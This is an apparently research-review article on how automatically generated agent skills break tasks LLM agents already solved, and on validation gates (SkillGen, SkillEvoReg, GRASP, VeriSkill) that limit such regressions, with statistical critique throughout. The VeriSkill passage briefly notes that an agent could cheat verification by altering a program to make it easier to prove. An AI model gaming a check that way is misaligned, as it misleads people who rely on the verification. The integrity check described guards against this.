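Ma and colleagues say that these skills looked useful on the validation tasks but disturbed correct behaviour on other tasks, and they call this overgeneralisation. The p-values, which are not from their paper, show how surprising the results would be if the skills had no overall effect. In that case, each discordant task would be equally likely to be a repair or a regression, like a coin flip. Mistral-Nemo has 13 discordant tasks, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 3 to 10 is:

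p = 2 · (1 + 13 + 78 + 286) / 2¹³ ≈ 0.09

The four numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero, one, two or three repairs. For Llama, a split of 51 to 57 is ordinary.

Neither result is significant at the 5% level, and even the p-value of 0.09 overstates the evidence. Ma and colleagues picked these two cases out of more than 80 because the scores had fallen, and results picked for being bad tend to look better when repeated. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) found a large effect of this kind on SkillsBench. They chose cases where a skill appeared to hurt performance in some of the runs, then checked runs they had held back. The average loss shrank from 56 points to 10 but did not disappear, so some of the harm was probably real.

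### Llama on ALFWorld

An approximate 95% confidence interval for the effect of Llama's skill runs from a 10-point loss to a 6-point gain. Llama gained 2.7 points with SkillGen on the in-distribution split. If outcomes changed about as often on both splits, the 5-point difference between them is less than one standard error, so it is weak evidence that the skill fails on unfamiliar tasks.

The split may also be more familiar than it sounds. Ma and colleagues describe it as containing new types of tasks, but *ReSkill* (2026) reports results for both splits under the same three groups of tasks. The splits probably differ mainly in the rooms where the tasks take place. *Rep2Skill* (2026) counts 134 tasks in this split, while SkillGen's test set has 255. If some of the 255 are repeats or close variants, the results contain less independent evidence than the test assumes.

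The skill repaired 20% of the tasks and broke 22%, while two runs of the same seed in the study by Zhou and colleagues differed on only 1.9% to 7.8% of tasks in each direction. The skill may have had large effects that nearly cancelled out, including real regressions, but Llama may also be a much less consistent model. If it had a 67% chance of solving every task, two runs without any skill would differ on 22% of tasks in each direction, close to the changes seen with the skill.

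That is an extreme case, because most models solve some tasks reliably and others almost never. Ma and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to 0. Accuracy on hosted services can still shift by a few points between runs at that setting, according to *M-GATE* (2026). Llama's loss of 2.35 points was slightly smaller than the standard deviations *ReSkill* reported across three random seeds on this ALFWorld split, which ranged from 2.4 to 4.1 points. Those runs used a small Qwen model with three ways of supplying skills.

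Luck could also explain why the skill passed the gate, even with 150 validation tasks. If the skill repaired and broke validation tasks at the same rates as held-out ones, it would have had about an 8% chance of reaching a net gain of eight. With eight such candidates and a correlation of one half between their results, at least one would pass about a third of the time. SkillGen could therefore have accepted a skill that was useless or slightly harmful on every kind of ALFWorld task.

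### Mistral-Nemo on yield prediction

Mistral-Nemo's skill is more likely to have made the model worse. With the skill, the model failed 10 of the 13 tasks it had solved without it, and rerun noise alone would have to be very large to cause that. But the result comes from single runs on 30 tasks, and the true loss is probably smaller than 23 points.

With only about nine validation tasks, a useless candidate can pass fairly easily, but one as harmful as this appears to be is much less likely to pass. At the held-out repair and regression rates, it would have about a 3% chance of passing in one round, and the chance that at least one of eight such candidates passed would be less than 20%. A lucky pass is therefore possible but not very likely, unless the single held-out run overstated the harm or the validation tasks differed from the held-out ones.

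The extra checks should have revealed a problem this large. If the skill also broke 77% of solved tasks in the pool, checking just ten of them would have shown about eight regressions. Perhaps the checks did show this but didn't affect whether the skill was accepted, or perhaps the skill did less damage on the tasks SkillGen had already used. The second explanation would fit overgeneralisation, because GPT-5.4-Mini had revised the skill in response to results on some of those tasks. Publishing the check results would help to settle this.

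Even if the harm is real, it may not be overgeneralisation as defined earlier, where a skill makes a recognisable kind of task worse. Ma and colleagues report how many tasks broke, but not what those tasks had in common. A skill that led the model to give answers in a format the grader couldn't read would also make it fail most of the tasks it had passed before. That would be a general defect, which a larger validation set could catch.

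### Runs that would tell the explanations apart

The easiest check is the rerun described earlier, in which both models attempt the same held-out tasks again without a skill. If only a few of Llama's successes turned into failures in the rerun, the skill would have caused most of Llama's 57 regressions, even though the average score barely changed.

The next step is to repeat the runs both with and without the skill. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) does this with five runs per task for each set of skills and five or ten runs without skills, then compares average success on each task. As a control, Zhang and Long randomly shuffle the "skill" and "no skill" labels among the runs of each task and repeat the analysis. Any harm that still appears comes from noise or from the method of analysis, because the shuffled labels no longer show which runs used the skill.

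More runs on the same 30 reactions would show whether Mistral-Nemo's skill harms predictions for those reactions, but finding out whether it harms yield prediction in general requires new ones. If the true loss is near 23 points, 100 new reactions would show it clearly, with a standard error of about 6 points. If Llama's true loss is 2.35 points, it would take about 3,000 new tasks, each run once with the skill and once without, for the loss to equal two standard errors. It makes more sense to look for particular kinds of household task on which Llama's skill causes large losses.

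Repeating the validation runs would test whether the skills passed by luck. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, requiring a win to repeat in a second run cut the share of unchanged candidates that passed from 24–41% to 6–17%, while still keeping 55–94% of candidates that truly solved two more tasks. If Mistral-Nemo's validation gain disappeared on a second run, the original pass was probably luck. Overgeneralisation would be much more plausible if both the validation gain and the loss on new tasks repeated.

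The tasks that keep failing should then have something in common. *SkillEvoReg* includes a check of this kind on 200 spreadsheet tasks, each run twice with an earlier version of a skill and twice with a later one. With the later version, 36 tasks got worse and 12 got better. Of the 36, 31 involved editing individual cells, and the skill had gained rules about clearing and blanking cells. This looks like overgeneralisation, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many of the 200 tasks involved such edits. Noise also played a part, since the size of the overall drop implies that at least 19 of the 36 tasks passed only one fewer run with the later version.

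*SkillEvoReg* does not treat the clearing rules as the proven cause, because other parts of the skill had also changed. The same caution would apply if the regressions of Llama or Mistral-Nemo turned out to cluster. Researchers could use traces of the failed runs to identify the rule likely to be responsible, then test the skill without it on new tasks of the same kind. If the old successes came back and most of the repairs remained, that would be strong evidence of overgeneralisation.

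## How a skill breaks tasks the model could already do

SkillGen reports how many tasks its two failed skills broke, but not what went wrong on them. Other researchers have looked for causes by comparing the logs of agents working with and without a skill. In the cases they describe, a skill changed how the agent read a question, replaced a method that worked, or made the agent apply a rule where it was wrong. Many of these comparisons use a single run per task, so some of the failures may have happened by chance.

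### How often skills do harm

Human-curated skills usually help, but not on every task. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 agents, each a model plus the software that runs it, on 87 professional tasks such as scheduling exams or estimating flood risk. Every agent attempted each task three times without skills and three times with them. With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5% and all 18 agents improved, but the pass rate fell on 13 of the 87 tasks.

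Jiang and colleagues report that in an earlier version of the benchmark, skills lowered the pass rate on 16 of 84 tasks, by as much as 39.3 points. In the current version, the largest loss is 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, which could be due to chance alone. Losses for individual agents can also be larger than the average over 18 agents shows, because the same skill may help one agent and hurt another.

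Li and colleagues read the logs from tasks where skills lowered the score and found three kinds of unhelpful skill. Some led agents to use a heavy optimisation method when a simpler one would do, as on a cruise-control task. Others replaced a coding approach that had worked better, or required a tool that the agent could not debug. Scores on these tasks fell by only 1.9 to 7.4 points, so a few of the failures explained this way may have been due to chance.

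Harm may be more common in ordinary use than in SkillsBench. SkillsBench included only tasks that were much easier with skills. The skills came from the top quarter on a quality score, and someone had matched them to the task. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a design for a new benchmark, adds a condition in which agents must choose from whatever skills are installed.

Three of the SkillsBench agents also wrote their own skills before attempting the tasks, and scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Bad advice doesn't explain the whole drop, because in 10 of the 12 logs that Li and colleagues audited from two of these agents, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. The third agent wrote the skill and solved the task in the same session, and on one task, writing the skill left no room for the answer.

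One skill also included a bad assumption, that the coordinates in a 3D scan were in millimetres. Two runs that relied on it calculated a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The human-curated skill contained a warning against this assumption. But Li and colleagues later changed the grader to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the question may have been ambiguous.

*SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports separate results for 20 SkillsBench tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 could already do. Without a skill, the model succeeded 94% of the time. Its success rate fell to 89% with human-curated skills and, on the tasks tested, to 45% with skills from an automated version of Anthropic's skill-creator. Choosing tasks for their high scores can exaggerate such a drop, but it can't account for all 49 points.

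Zhang and colleagues also report that success fell from 40% to 14% on seven tasks where human-curated skills hurt. The same selection problem makes this figure less reliable. They grouped these tasks together because success fell on them, so the drop would probably be smaller in a new set of runs.

### Skills that models write from their own logs

*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often skills made performance worse across 150 combinations of models and domains. Six models attempted training tasks in five domains, and five models wrote skills from the logs. Each of the six then attempted held-out tasks using the skills written from its own logs, with three runs per task. Performance improved in about three quarters of the combinations and got worse in about one quarter. It got worse in 13% of the combinations for spreadsheets, 13% for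 software repair and 47% for ALFWorld's household tasks.

Of the 37 combinations that got worse, 20 lost 2 points or less, and the largest loss was 5.7. The ALFWorld percentages are consistent with a test set of 134 tasks, where a loss of 2.5 points is about three tasks. Huang and colleagues also compared all five of a model's skill scores with the same no-skill score, so a no-skill score that was high by chance could make several skills look harmful at once. This matters for ALFWorld, where three models account for 12 of the 14 losses.

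Reading a skill was a poor way to predict whether it would help. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skills and asked which would work better. It was right for 46.4% of 151 pairs, which is close to chance. When the two skills' effects differed by at least 5 points, it was right only 15.8% of the time, so the skill it found more convincing was usually the worse one.

In one pair of spreadsheet skills, the better one told the agent to compute values itself, because formulas may never be calculated if no spreadsheet program is running. It raised GPT-5.4's score by 14.7 points. The other skill gave sensible but general advice, such as working out exactly what the task requires before writing code, and raised the score by 4.3 points.

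From pairs like this, Huang and colleagues identified three features of useful skills. Such skills explain why agents fail, give concrete steps that name the relevant tools or objects, and forbid specific risky actions. When GPT-5.4 judged the skills on these features, its accuracy on the same 151 pairs rose to 73.8%. Its accuracy would probably be lower on new skills, because the features came from the same set of results.

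Huang and colleagues then added the three features to the instructions for writing skills. The new skills beat the original ones in all nine combinations they tested, by an average of 1.55 points, but could still leave a model worse off than having no skill. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-35B scored 57.2% with no skill, 53.7% with the original skill and 54.1% with the new one.

Whether a skill helps also depends on which model uses it. One spreadsheet skill raised scores for all six models, by 1.8 to 9.5 points, while another lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points. Based on the logs, one possible reason is that a sound procedure can still break a task if the model can't carry it out reliably. With skills, Qwen3.5-9B more often edited workbooks in place instead of rewriting whole tables. This preserved the workbook's structure, but the method was more complicated and the small model made more mistakes.

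### Repairs and regressions on office tasks

In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama looked at individual tasks to find out why skills break them. They used 94 OfficeQA-Pro questions about US Treasury documents and 392 SpreadsheetBench tasks. Three agents attempted every task once without skills and once with each of three skill libraries, for a total of 5,832 runs.

An analyst step first identified recurring causes of failure in the runs without skills. Three skill-writing tools (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and one by Tank and Nama) then turned this list into libraries of 3 to 23 skills. The agents reran the benchmark with each library, so the skills seem to have been tested on the same tasks whose failures had shaped them. Repairs may therefore be more frequent here than on new tasks.

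The table adds up the results for the three libraries. Percentages are shares of all the comparisons in that row.

| Agent and benchmark | Comparisons | Repairs | Regressions | Tasks on which the agent opened a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, OfficeQA-Pro | 282 | 45 (16.0%) | 31 (11.0%) | 73–91% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OfficeQA-Pro | 282 | 44 (15.6%) | 37 (13.1%) | 99–100% |
| Sonnet 4.6, OfficeQA-Pro | 282 | 33 (11.7%) | 13 (4.6%) | 34–45% |
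| MiniMax-M2.7, SpreadsheetBench | 1,176 | 155 (13.2%) | 115 (9.8%) | 5–14% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, SpreadsheetBench | 1,176 | 88 (7.5%) | 73 (6.2%) | 0–1% |
| Sonnet 4.6, SpreadsheetBench | 1,176 | 188 (16.0%) | 55 (4.7%) | 49–81% |

Across all 18 conditions (three agents, two benchmarks and three libraries), regressions cancelled 59% of the 553 repairs. Every library broke at least two tasks, but none had a net loss. Only three of the 18 net gains remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three were with Sonnet on SpreadsheetBench, and they account for 133 of the total net gain of 229.

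Counting the tasks a library breaks can change which library looks best. With Sonnet on OfficeQA-Pro, the three libraries fixed 10, 11 and 12 tasks and broke 2, 4 and 7, respectively, so the library with the fewest fixes had the largest net gain. However, the differences are only a few tasks, and each condition ran once.

### Three ways to lose a correct answer

Tank and Nama compared the logs for all 81 OfficeQA-Pro regressions and sorted them by apparent cause. They use "grounding" to mean finding and reading the right inputs, and "verification" to mean checking the output.

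| Category | What happened | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding displacement | The agent opened a skill and then used the wrong table, figure or definition | 59 |
| Skill-description osmosis | The agent opened no skill, but the descriptions in its context appear to have changed the answer | 14 |
| Grounding and verification displacement | The agent used a wrong input and also missed a check | 3 |
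| Other | No sign that the skills had an influence, or no readable log | 5 |

A skill's description can change a model's answer even if the model never opens the skill. One question asked for the average customs-duty rate over three years around 1940. Without skills, Sonnet correctly answered 37.708%. With any one of the three libraries installed, it answered 38.757%, although it never opened a skill and saw only the names and descriptions. The descriptions contained the word "revised", which Tank and Nama think led Sonnet to look for a revised figure.

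A spreadsheet task asked for "the number of the last day" in a list of dates. Without skills, MiniMax wrote 10, the day of the month, as the grader expected. With each skill library, it wrote 45301, Excel's internal number for the full date. The instruction was ambiguous, and one skill's description, which mentioned applying the correct number format, may have led the agent to the second reading.

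**Procedures that override how the agent reads its inputs.** Another question asked how much US public-works spending had differed between 1934 and 1946. Without skills, MiniMax subtracted 407 from 549 and correctly got 142. With one of the libraries, it opened two skills on finding figures and doing arithmetic, used 949 instead of 549 for 1934, and got 542. Tank and Nama attribute the wrong figure to the search procedure, but the two figures differ by only one digit, so a simple misreading could also explain the error.

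*SkillAligner* (2026) includes a case that links the advice more directly to the mistake. A shopper wanted a "sound column" subwoofer with Bluetooth for less than $660. Without skills, the agent kept "sound column" in its search and bought a suitable product in three steps. With a skill that recommended searching for only a few distinguishing attributes, the agent dropped the phrase, which named the type of product the shopper wanted, and the purchase failed. Shorter searches are often better, but this rule did not distinguish optional details from the product itself.

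**A skill's procedures can displace checking.** The main example is a question about federal spending on the courts that required three numbers. MiniMax got all three right without skills. With the skill library from OpenAI's tool, it gave average growth as 2.87% instead of 2.81% and did not catch the error. With the library from Anthropic's tool, it also used a wrong figure and never reached a checked final answer.

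The evidence for this mechanism is thin. All three regressions that involve a missed check also involve a wrong input, so none of the 81 regressions shows the mechanism on its own. Tank and Nama also cite a case where the agent reported a change of −4.816% although the question asked for the absolute value, but they classified it as a grounding error.

Tank and Nama argue that checking matters more on SpreadsheetBench, because 226 of 663 failed answers with formulas were correct when a full spreadsheet program calculated them. This shows that the benchmark's grader made mistakes, but it isn't evidence that a skill stopped the agent from checking its work. In one task, the agent switched to a correct formula that used Excel's AGGREGATE function, which the grader could not calculate, and its score fell from nine correct cells to none. They count 32 such grading errors among the 243 SpreadsheetBench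 regressions.

### How many regressions could be chance

The 324 regressions are 7.4% of the 4,374 comparisons, near the top of the 1.9–7.8% range that Zhou and colleagues found between reruns of an unchanged seed. They used different models and tasks, so the range is only a rough guide, but it shows that a 7% regression rate can occur without a harmful skill.

Noise adds to both repairs and regressions, so it also distorts the 59% figure. If chance repaired 5% of the tasks and broke another 5%, that would be about 219 each way. Subtracting these would leave 334 repairs and 105 regressions, so real regressions would cancel about 31% of real repairs. The subtraction is crude, because chance can also hide a real effect, but it shows that the percentage depends heavily on the noise level, which Tank and Nama did not measure.

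GPT-5.4-mini's runs on SpreadsheetBench come close to a placebo test. The agent almost never opened a skill, so only the skills' descriptions could have had an effect. Still, 7.5% of tasks went from fail to pass and 6.2% from pass to fail. Tank and Nama attribute 25 of the 73 regressions to the descriptions, an effect they call osmosis, and also credit descriptions with many of the repairs. But if the library had done nothing, we would also expect nearly equal numbers of repairs and regressions. In that case, chance could explain most of the regressions in other runs on this benchmark with similar regression rates.

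Tank and Nama recognise that single runs are noisy and offer two kinds of evidence that their results aren't due to chance. The first is that an answer sometimes changes in the same way with all three libraries. For example, the customs-duty rate came out as the same wrong number all three times, which seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

But all three libraries are compared with the same single run without skills, and that run may have been correct by luck. If Sonnet normally answers the question correctly one time in four, the chance of a correct answer without skills and three wrong ones with them is 0.25 × 0.75³, or about 11%. The three wrong answers could be identical because each run made the same plausible misreading and did the same arithmetic. With 94 questions and three agents, a few such patterns would probably appear even if descriptions had no effect.

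The other evidence comes from the logs. If a skill's wording matches the agent's mistake, the failure is less likely to be due to chance, especially if the agent opened the skill and then followed a specific instruction in it. The match is weaker evidence when it rests on one common word in a set of descriptions. The evidence is also weaker because one person did all the coding and knew which tasks had failed.

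The grounding category is also very broad. Of its 59 cases, 57 come from MiniMax and GPT-5.4-mini, which opened skills on most or all OfficeQA-Pro tasks. The hard part of these questions is finding the right figure, so even a random mistake would usually involve a wrong input and occur after the agent had opened a skill. The count is therefore a good indication of where answers went wrong, but not of how often the skill caused the error.

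Repeated runs would help show how many regressions a skill causes. *EconSkills* (2026) reports three runs per condition for web agents on 100 held-out variants of economic-data tasks. With a matching skill, success rose from 41.0% to 49.3%, with 46 repairs and 21 regressions. The reported p-value of 0.003 is probably somewhat too small because it treats 300 results from 100 variants as independent, but the average benefit looks real. The regressions are 7% of the results, about the same rate as in Tank and Nama's study. Without comparing runs that lack the skill to each other, it is still unclear how many of these regressions the skill caused.

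Tank and Nama suggest testing agents with no library, with descriptions only, and with full access to the skills. Running each condition several times would help distinguish the effect of seeing descriptions from the effect of opening skills, and both from random variation between runs. For the customs-duty question, as few as ten more runs without skills would show whether 37.708% was Sonnet's usual answer.

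### How rules become too broad

SkillEvolver provides the clearest example of an overly broad rule. It writes a skill after trying one version of a task, then tests the skill on another. For a form-filling task, the training version used a medical intake form and the test used a California small-claims form. The skill included a rule to fill in only the fields that the case description mentions. That works for the medical form, but on the court form the user must tick "no" for some questions when the description doesn't mention the topic.

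All five test runs with the skill failed. Most of its instructions transferred, including those for ticking boxes and ordering pages, and 43 of 47 checks passed. The four that failed all concerned the default "no" boxes, a pattern that closely matches the rule and is hard to explain by chance.

It is less certain that the skill broke something the model could already do. Zhang and colleagues report four successes in four runs without a skill. SkillEvolver uses four runs to explore the training version and five for the final test, so these successes may have been on the training version, the medical form. If so, the model might have failed the court form without the skill too. A few runs on the court form without a skill would show whether the model could already do it.

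SkillEvolver's second round of refinement used the same medical form, which led it to word the rule more firmly. More attempts at that form could not reveal the exception. A separate session checks each skill for overfitting, mainly by looking for leftovers from the training task, such as file names or fixed values. The rule about leaving fields blank had no such leftovers, and its general wording made it too broad.

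Instructions for writing skills can encourage such rules. Huang and colleagues told their models to make each lesson "maximally broad in coverage" and to leave out task-specific details. This discourages a model from copying answers into a skill, but it can also remove the condition that made a rule correct. For example, "Leave unmentioned fields empty on medical intake forms" would have been safer than the general rule.

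Rewriting a whole skill can cause similar damage. In *SkillEvoReg*, Nie and colleagues describe an update to a spreadsheet skill that changed 4 of its 14 main sections. After a validation check found a regression, a language model was supposed to make a local repair, but it had access to the whole skill and changed all 14 sections. The skill shrank from 2,679 to 1,450 words, and only 6 of its 47 bullet points kept their wording.

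After the rewrite, accuracy on 200 test tasks fell from 60.5% to 48.5%. The model failed 32 tasks it had previously solved and solved 8 it had previously failed. If the rewrite had made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.0002. Nie and colleagues chose this case because it went badly, which weakens that figure, but luck is still unlikely to explain the whole loss.

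The rewrite changed instructions that had been working, but it isn't clear which changes caused the failures. Some rules may have lost their exceptions and become too broad, and others may have disappeared. The system also saved the new version without testing it. Nie and colleagues now use software to limit which parts of a skill the model can edit, because asking it to make a local change was not enough.

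They also looked for a slower form of overfitting by running SkillOpt on spreadsheet tasks for eight passes without a validation gate. They tested each version on 40 tasks with familiar workbook structures and 40 with more varied ones, such as multiple sheets. From the fourth pass to the eighth, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 61.7% on the familiar structures and fell from 46.7% to 37.5% on the varied ones. By the end, the skill was almost 24 times its original length.

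This trend would fit a skill that was becoming too specialised, but it depends on starting at the fourth pass, which had the best score on the varied workbooks, probably partly by luck. The gap between the two sets was 27.5 points after the first pass and 24.2 points at the end. Accuracy on the varied workbooks was still far above the original skill's 12.5%.

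## Gates that protect tasks already solved

Greedy acceptance keeps any edit that raises the average score, even if the edit breaks tasks already solved, so some newer systems add a rule to limit these regressions. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tests such a rule most thoroughly. Its system, also called GRASP, accepts an edit only if it produces a net gain and stays within a regression budget, which limits how many solved tasks the edit may break. The experiments strongly support testing every edit before accepting it, but give weaker support for the budget. GRASP also checks so few solved tasks that an accepted edit could still break one in ten solved tasks.

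### Gates that look only at the score

SkillOpt uses greedy acceptance, so it accepts a change only if the validation score rises, and it rejects ties. Its maths benchmark has 35 training tasks, which implies about 18 validation tasks under SkillOpt's usual split. SkillOpt would therefore accept a change that raised the number of solved validation tasks by just one.

SkillOpt also makes at most four edits per step, falling to two later in the run, so no single candidate can rewrite the whole skill. It keeps a list of rejected edits and the drop in score that followed each one, and shows the list to the writing model for the rest of that pass through the training tasks. When Microsoft removed the list, test scores fell by 1.6 points on search questions, 4.6 on spreadsheets and 2.4 on maths. However, the gate is noisy, so it can reject a good edit by chance, and the writing model will probably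 avoid that edit afterwards.

SkillOpt considers regressions when it writes edits, but not when it accepts them. From the second pass on, it runs 20 training tasks with the old and the new skill and sorts them into improvements, regressions, persistent failures and stable successes. The writing model then adds guidance that should prioritise preventing regressions. Removing this step, along with the optimiser's notes on which kinds of edit work, lowered the spreadsheet score from 77.5 to 55.0, but lowered the other two benchmark scores by less than two points each. Microsoft's component ablations don't include a version without the gate, so they don't show how much the gate contributes.

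*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested greedy acceptance by running SkillOpt with four open models on five benchmarks. The share of already solved tasks that failed after an accepted edit was 2% to 6% on search questions, 14% to 20% on spreadsheets and 39% to 46% on OfficeQA. Some of these failures are noise from rerunning the tasks, which the paper did not measure separately.

They then replaced only the gate. In the new version, a regression can cost more than a repair earns, and an edit may break only a limited share of the solved tasks:

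w − λℓ > 0 and ℓ/n ≤ τ

Here w is the number of repairs, ℓ the number of regressions and n the number of validation tasks the incumbent solves. The weight λ is at least 1, and τ is the regression budget. With λ = 2, an edit that breaks nine tasks must repair at least 19. This task-by-task comparison raised the final score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 6.2 points on average. Adding a significance test raised it by another 2.5 points.

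With the full gate, the share of broken tasks fell to zero in 13 of the 20 combinations. That is suspicious, because even an unedited skill usually fails a few solved tasks on a rerun. The gate may have accepted hardly any edits in those combinations, or the figure may come from the same validation runs that the gate used to reject edits. The higher final scores are better evidence that the gate helps.

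### What VeriSkill means by integrity

*VeriSkill* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) requires a candidate to score strictly higher on validation and to preserve the "integrity" of every validation task, meaning that the agent's output must leave the original program's behaviour unchanged. The integrity rule does not require solved tasks to stay solved.

The condition makes sense for their subject, program verification. The agent adds annotations to a C program, or translates it into the language Dafny, so that a tool can prove it correct. The agent could cheat by changing the program into one that is easier to prove correct, which the integrity check catches. But a candidate that repairs four validation tasks and breaks three still passes, as long as none of its outputs tampers with a program.

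In an earlier round of tests, VeriSkill does reject candidates that turn a pass into a failure. But those tests use tasks from the group of failures that the new lesson is supposed to fix, so they include few solved tasks that a candidate could break.

The integrity check can also block a useful skill. With 20 validation tasks, as on the Dafny track, an agent that alters the program in 2% of attempts, with or without the skill, would fail the check about a third of the time.

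With Claude Opus 4.8, VeriSkill's finished skill solved 57.3% of the Dafny test tasks, compared with 14.0% without a skill. When Jia and colleagues removed the earlier round of testing and revision, the rate fell to 36.0%. They kept the final gate in place, so the 21-point drop shows the benefit of revising a skill against similar failures and doesn't measure the gate's effect.

### How GRASP accepts an edit

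Moll and colleagues developed GRASP mainly on MedAgentBench, where an agent uses a simulated hospital record system to look up patient data, check medication orders and write new entries in an exact format. The benchmark has 300 tasks of ten types. Two types stay out of training, and the other eight supply 96 training tasks, 80 validation tasks and 64 test tasks.

A GRASP skill has a trigger, a rule, an example and sometimes a check. The library holds at most ten skills and goes into the context of every task. In the terms used earlier it works more like a prompt, because an edit to any skill can affect any task. Each update has six steps:

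1. The agent attempts a batch of 48 training tasks with the current library.
2. A language model labels each failure by its cause, and GRASP groups failures with the same label. A label such as "date filter omitted" is useful because it points to a fix, while "wrong answer" does not.
3. Starting with the largest group, a writing model proposes up to four edits. Each adds, changes or removes a skill. The writing model sees the group's failed runs, some successful runs and the labels of the other groups.
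4. GRASP draws a probe, a small set of up to 36 test runs, from training tasks outside the batch. Half of the tasks failed when the agent last attempted them, and half passed.
5. The agent attempts the probe with the current library and again with each candidate.
6. GRASP accepts the best candidate that meets two conditions. If none does, the library stays as it is.

Let F(c) be the number of previously failed tasks that pass with candidate c, and R(c) the number of previously passed tasks that fail with it. F₀ and R₀ are the same counts for the current library. The conditions are:

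[F(c) − F₀] − [R(c) − R₀] > 0

R(c) ≤ R₀

The first requires a net gain, and the second is the regression budget. An invented example shows how they work together:

| Library | Passes among 18 previously failed tasks | Failures among 18 previously passed tasks | Net gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 4 | 2 | | |
| Candidate A | 10 | 3 | 5 | Rejected, over budget |
| Candidate B | 7 | 2 | 3 | Accepted |
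| Candidate C | 5 | 1 | 2 | Within budget, but lower gain than B |

The fresh run of the current library matters because the old labels come from single attempts, some made with an earlier library. In the example, four tasks labeled "failed" now pass without any edit. SkillGen compares every candidate with one stored run, so it would count such tasks as repaired.

The budget is looser than a ban on breaking solved tasks. It compares totals, so candidate B could break two tasks that the current library solves if it also recovered the two that the library fails. It also covers only the previously passed half, so a candidate could break all four tasks that the current library solves in the other half if it repaired enough others.

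### Narrowing a rule's trigger

If the winning candidate still fails any previously passed task, GRASP tries to narrow it. The writing model gets the proposal and the failed runs, then either restricts the trigger or adds an exception that keeps the original repairs. The earlier spreadsheet rule, "always write a formula", might become "write a formula unless another program will import the file".

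The agent then attempts the same probe with the revised skill. GRASP uses the revision only if it has a strictly higher net gain than the original candidate and stays within the budget. Otherwise, it uses the original.

This step targets overgeneralisation. But the writing model has now read runs from the probe, so the probe tasks are no longer unseen for that revision. A new exception may fit the two or three tasks that prompted it and miss others of the same kind. Direct copying of answers seems to be less of a problem. Moll and colleagues audited 106 finished libraries and found no answers from validation or test tasks in the triggers, rules or checks, apart from a few general medical constants.

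### What happens without the gate or the budget

The ablations use gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for both the tasks and the writing. Moll and colleagues ran each altered version three times. The last column gives the standard deviation between runs, in points.

| Version | Test accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Full GRASP | 88.8% | 5.8 |
| No grouping of failures | 84.4% | 3.1 |
| No regression budget | 81.8% | 1.8 |
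| Scored on previously failed tasks only | 80.2% | 13.7 |
| Can add skills but not change or remove them | 80.2% | 9.4 |
| Probe run, but the writing model picks the edit | 70.8% | 14.0 |
| Probe run, but GRASP picks an edit at random | 67.2% | 10.2 |
| No gate, four edits per batch | 63.5% | 3.9 |
| No gate, one edit per batch | 40.1% | 11.3 |
| No skills | 40.6% | 3.9 |

Without the gate, accuracy fell by 25 points with four edits per batch and by 49 points with one edit per batch, which left the agent no better than with no skills. Every version kept whichever of its five saved libraries scored best on the 80 validation tasks, so checking finished libraries did not make up for skipping the check on each edit.

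The two versions that ran the probe but ignored the results also did much worse than full GRASP, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. One of them, which picked at random from four edits, scored 67.2%, while applying a single untested edit scored 40.1%. The single edit always addresses the largest group of failures, while the four usually address different groups, so variety in the proposals probably accounts for part of GRASP's success.

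The evidence for the budget is weaker. The 7-point loss without it is four or five of the 64 test tasks, or only about two standard errors with so few runs. Scoring on failed tasks alone gave results that varied too much to show a clear difference from the full method.

Tests of two other systems give some support for regression checks. *MultiEvoSkill* (2026) reports that removing its minimum-degradation check lowered scores on three benchmarks by 13.3, 7.9 and 4.2 points. Without its evidence gate, the system in *Skill-V* (2026) committed 46 revisions, nine of which did worse on at least one measure when the system replayed earlier tasks.

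GRASP's large gains also carried over well from validation to test. With gpt-oss-120b, accuracy rose by 49.6 points on the validation set and 48.2 on the test set. Across all five models, validation overstated the gain on MedAgentBench by about 3 points on average. On a redesigned second version of the benchmark, where GPT-4.1 had less room to improve, its validation accuracy rose by 7.9 points while its test accuracy fell by 0.2. Even with a good gate on individual edits, the final validation score isn't a reliable measure of a small gain.

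### The same gate on five other methods

If the gate explains GRASP's success, it should help other methods too, so Moll and colleagues added it to five rivals. Two append correction notes to a growing memory, either after each failed task or after each batch. ExpeL keeps a list of general rules, SkillX extracts skills from successful runs, and Evo-MedAgent stores past cases and rules and retrieves the relevant ones.

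The table shows accuracy before and after adding the gate, with each method making its usual number of proposals. GRASP proposes one edit per batch here. "Familiar" means unseen tasks of the eight types used in training, and "new" means tasks of the two types excluded from training.

| Method | Familiar, no gate | Familiar, gate | New, no gate | New, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, updated per task | 41.2% | 45.6% | 16.7% | 17.3% |
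| Memory, updated per batch | 34.4% | 49.4% | 13.0% | 13.7% |
| ExpeL | 49.1% | 52.2% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| SkillX | 53.1% | 57.5% | 21.3% | 20.0% |
| Evo-MedAgent | 67.8% | 69.4% | 31.3% | 30.7% |
| GRASP, one edit | 40.1% | 73.4% | 27.2% | 50.9% |

All five rivals improved on familiar types, by 1.6 to 15.0 points. Several of these gains are within the variation between runs, but all five are unlikely to have gone up by luck. None clearly improved on new types, where the changes ranged from −1.3 to +0.7 points. When the rivals were also given four proposals, they still scored well below full GRASP. The best gated rival reached 62.2% on familiar types and at most 26.1% on new ones, while full GRASP reached 88.8% and 56.3%.

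A gate can keep whatever works on familiar tasks, but passing it is weak evidence of how well a prompt or skill will work on task types that the probe doesn't contain.

Moll and colleagues attribute the difference to what the gate is applied to. GRASP's library is small, and the system can change or delete a skill that no longer helps. A memory that only grows fills up with old notes, and even a perfect gate on new notes can't remove them. By the end of training, GRASP's library averaged five skills and 5,600 tokens, while the two growing memories held about 35,000 tokens.

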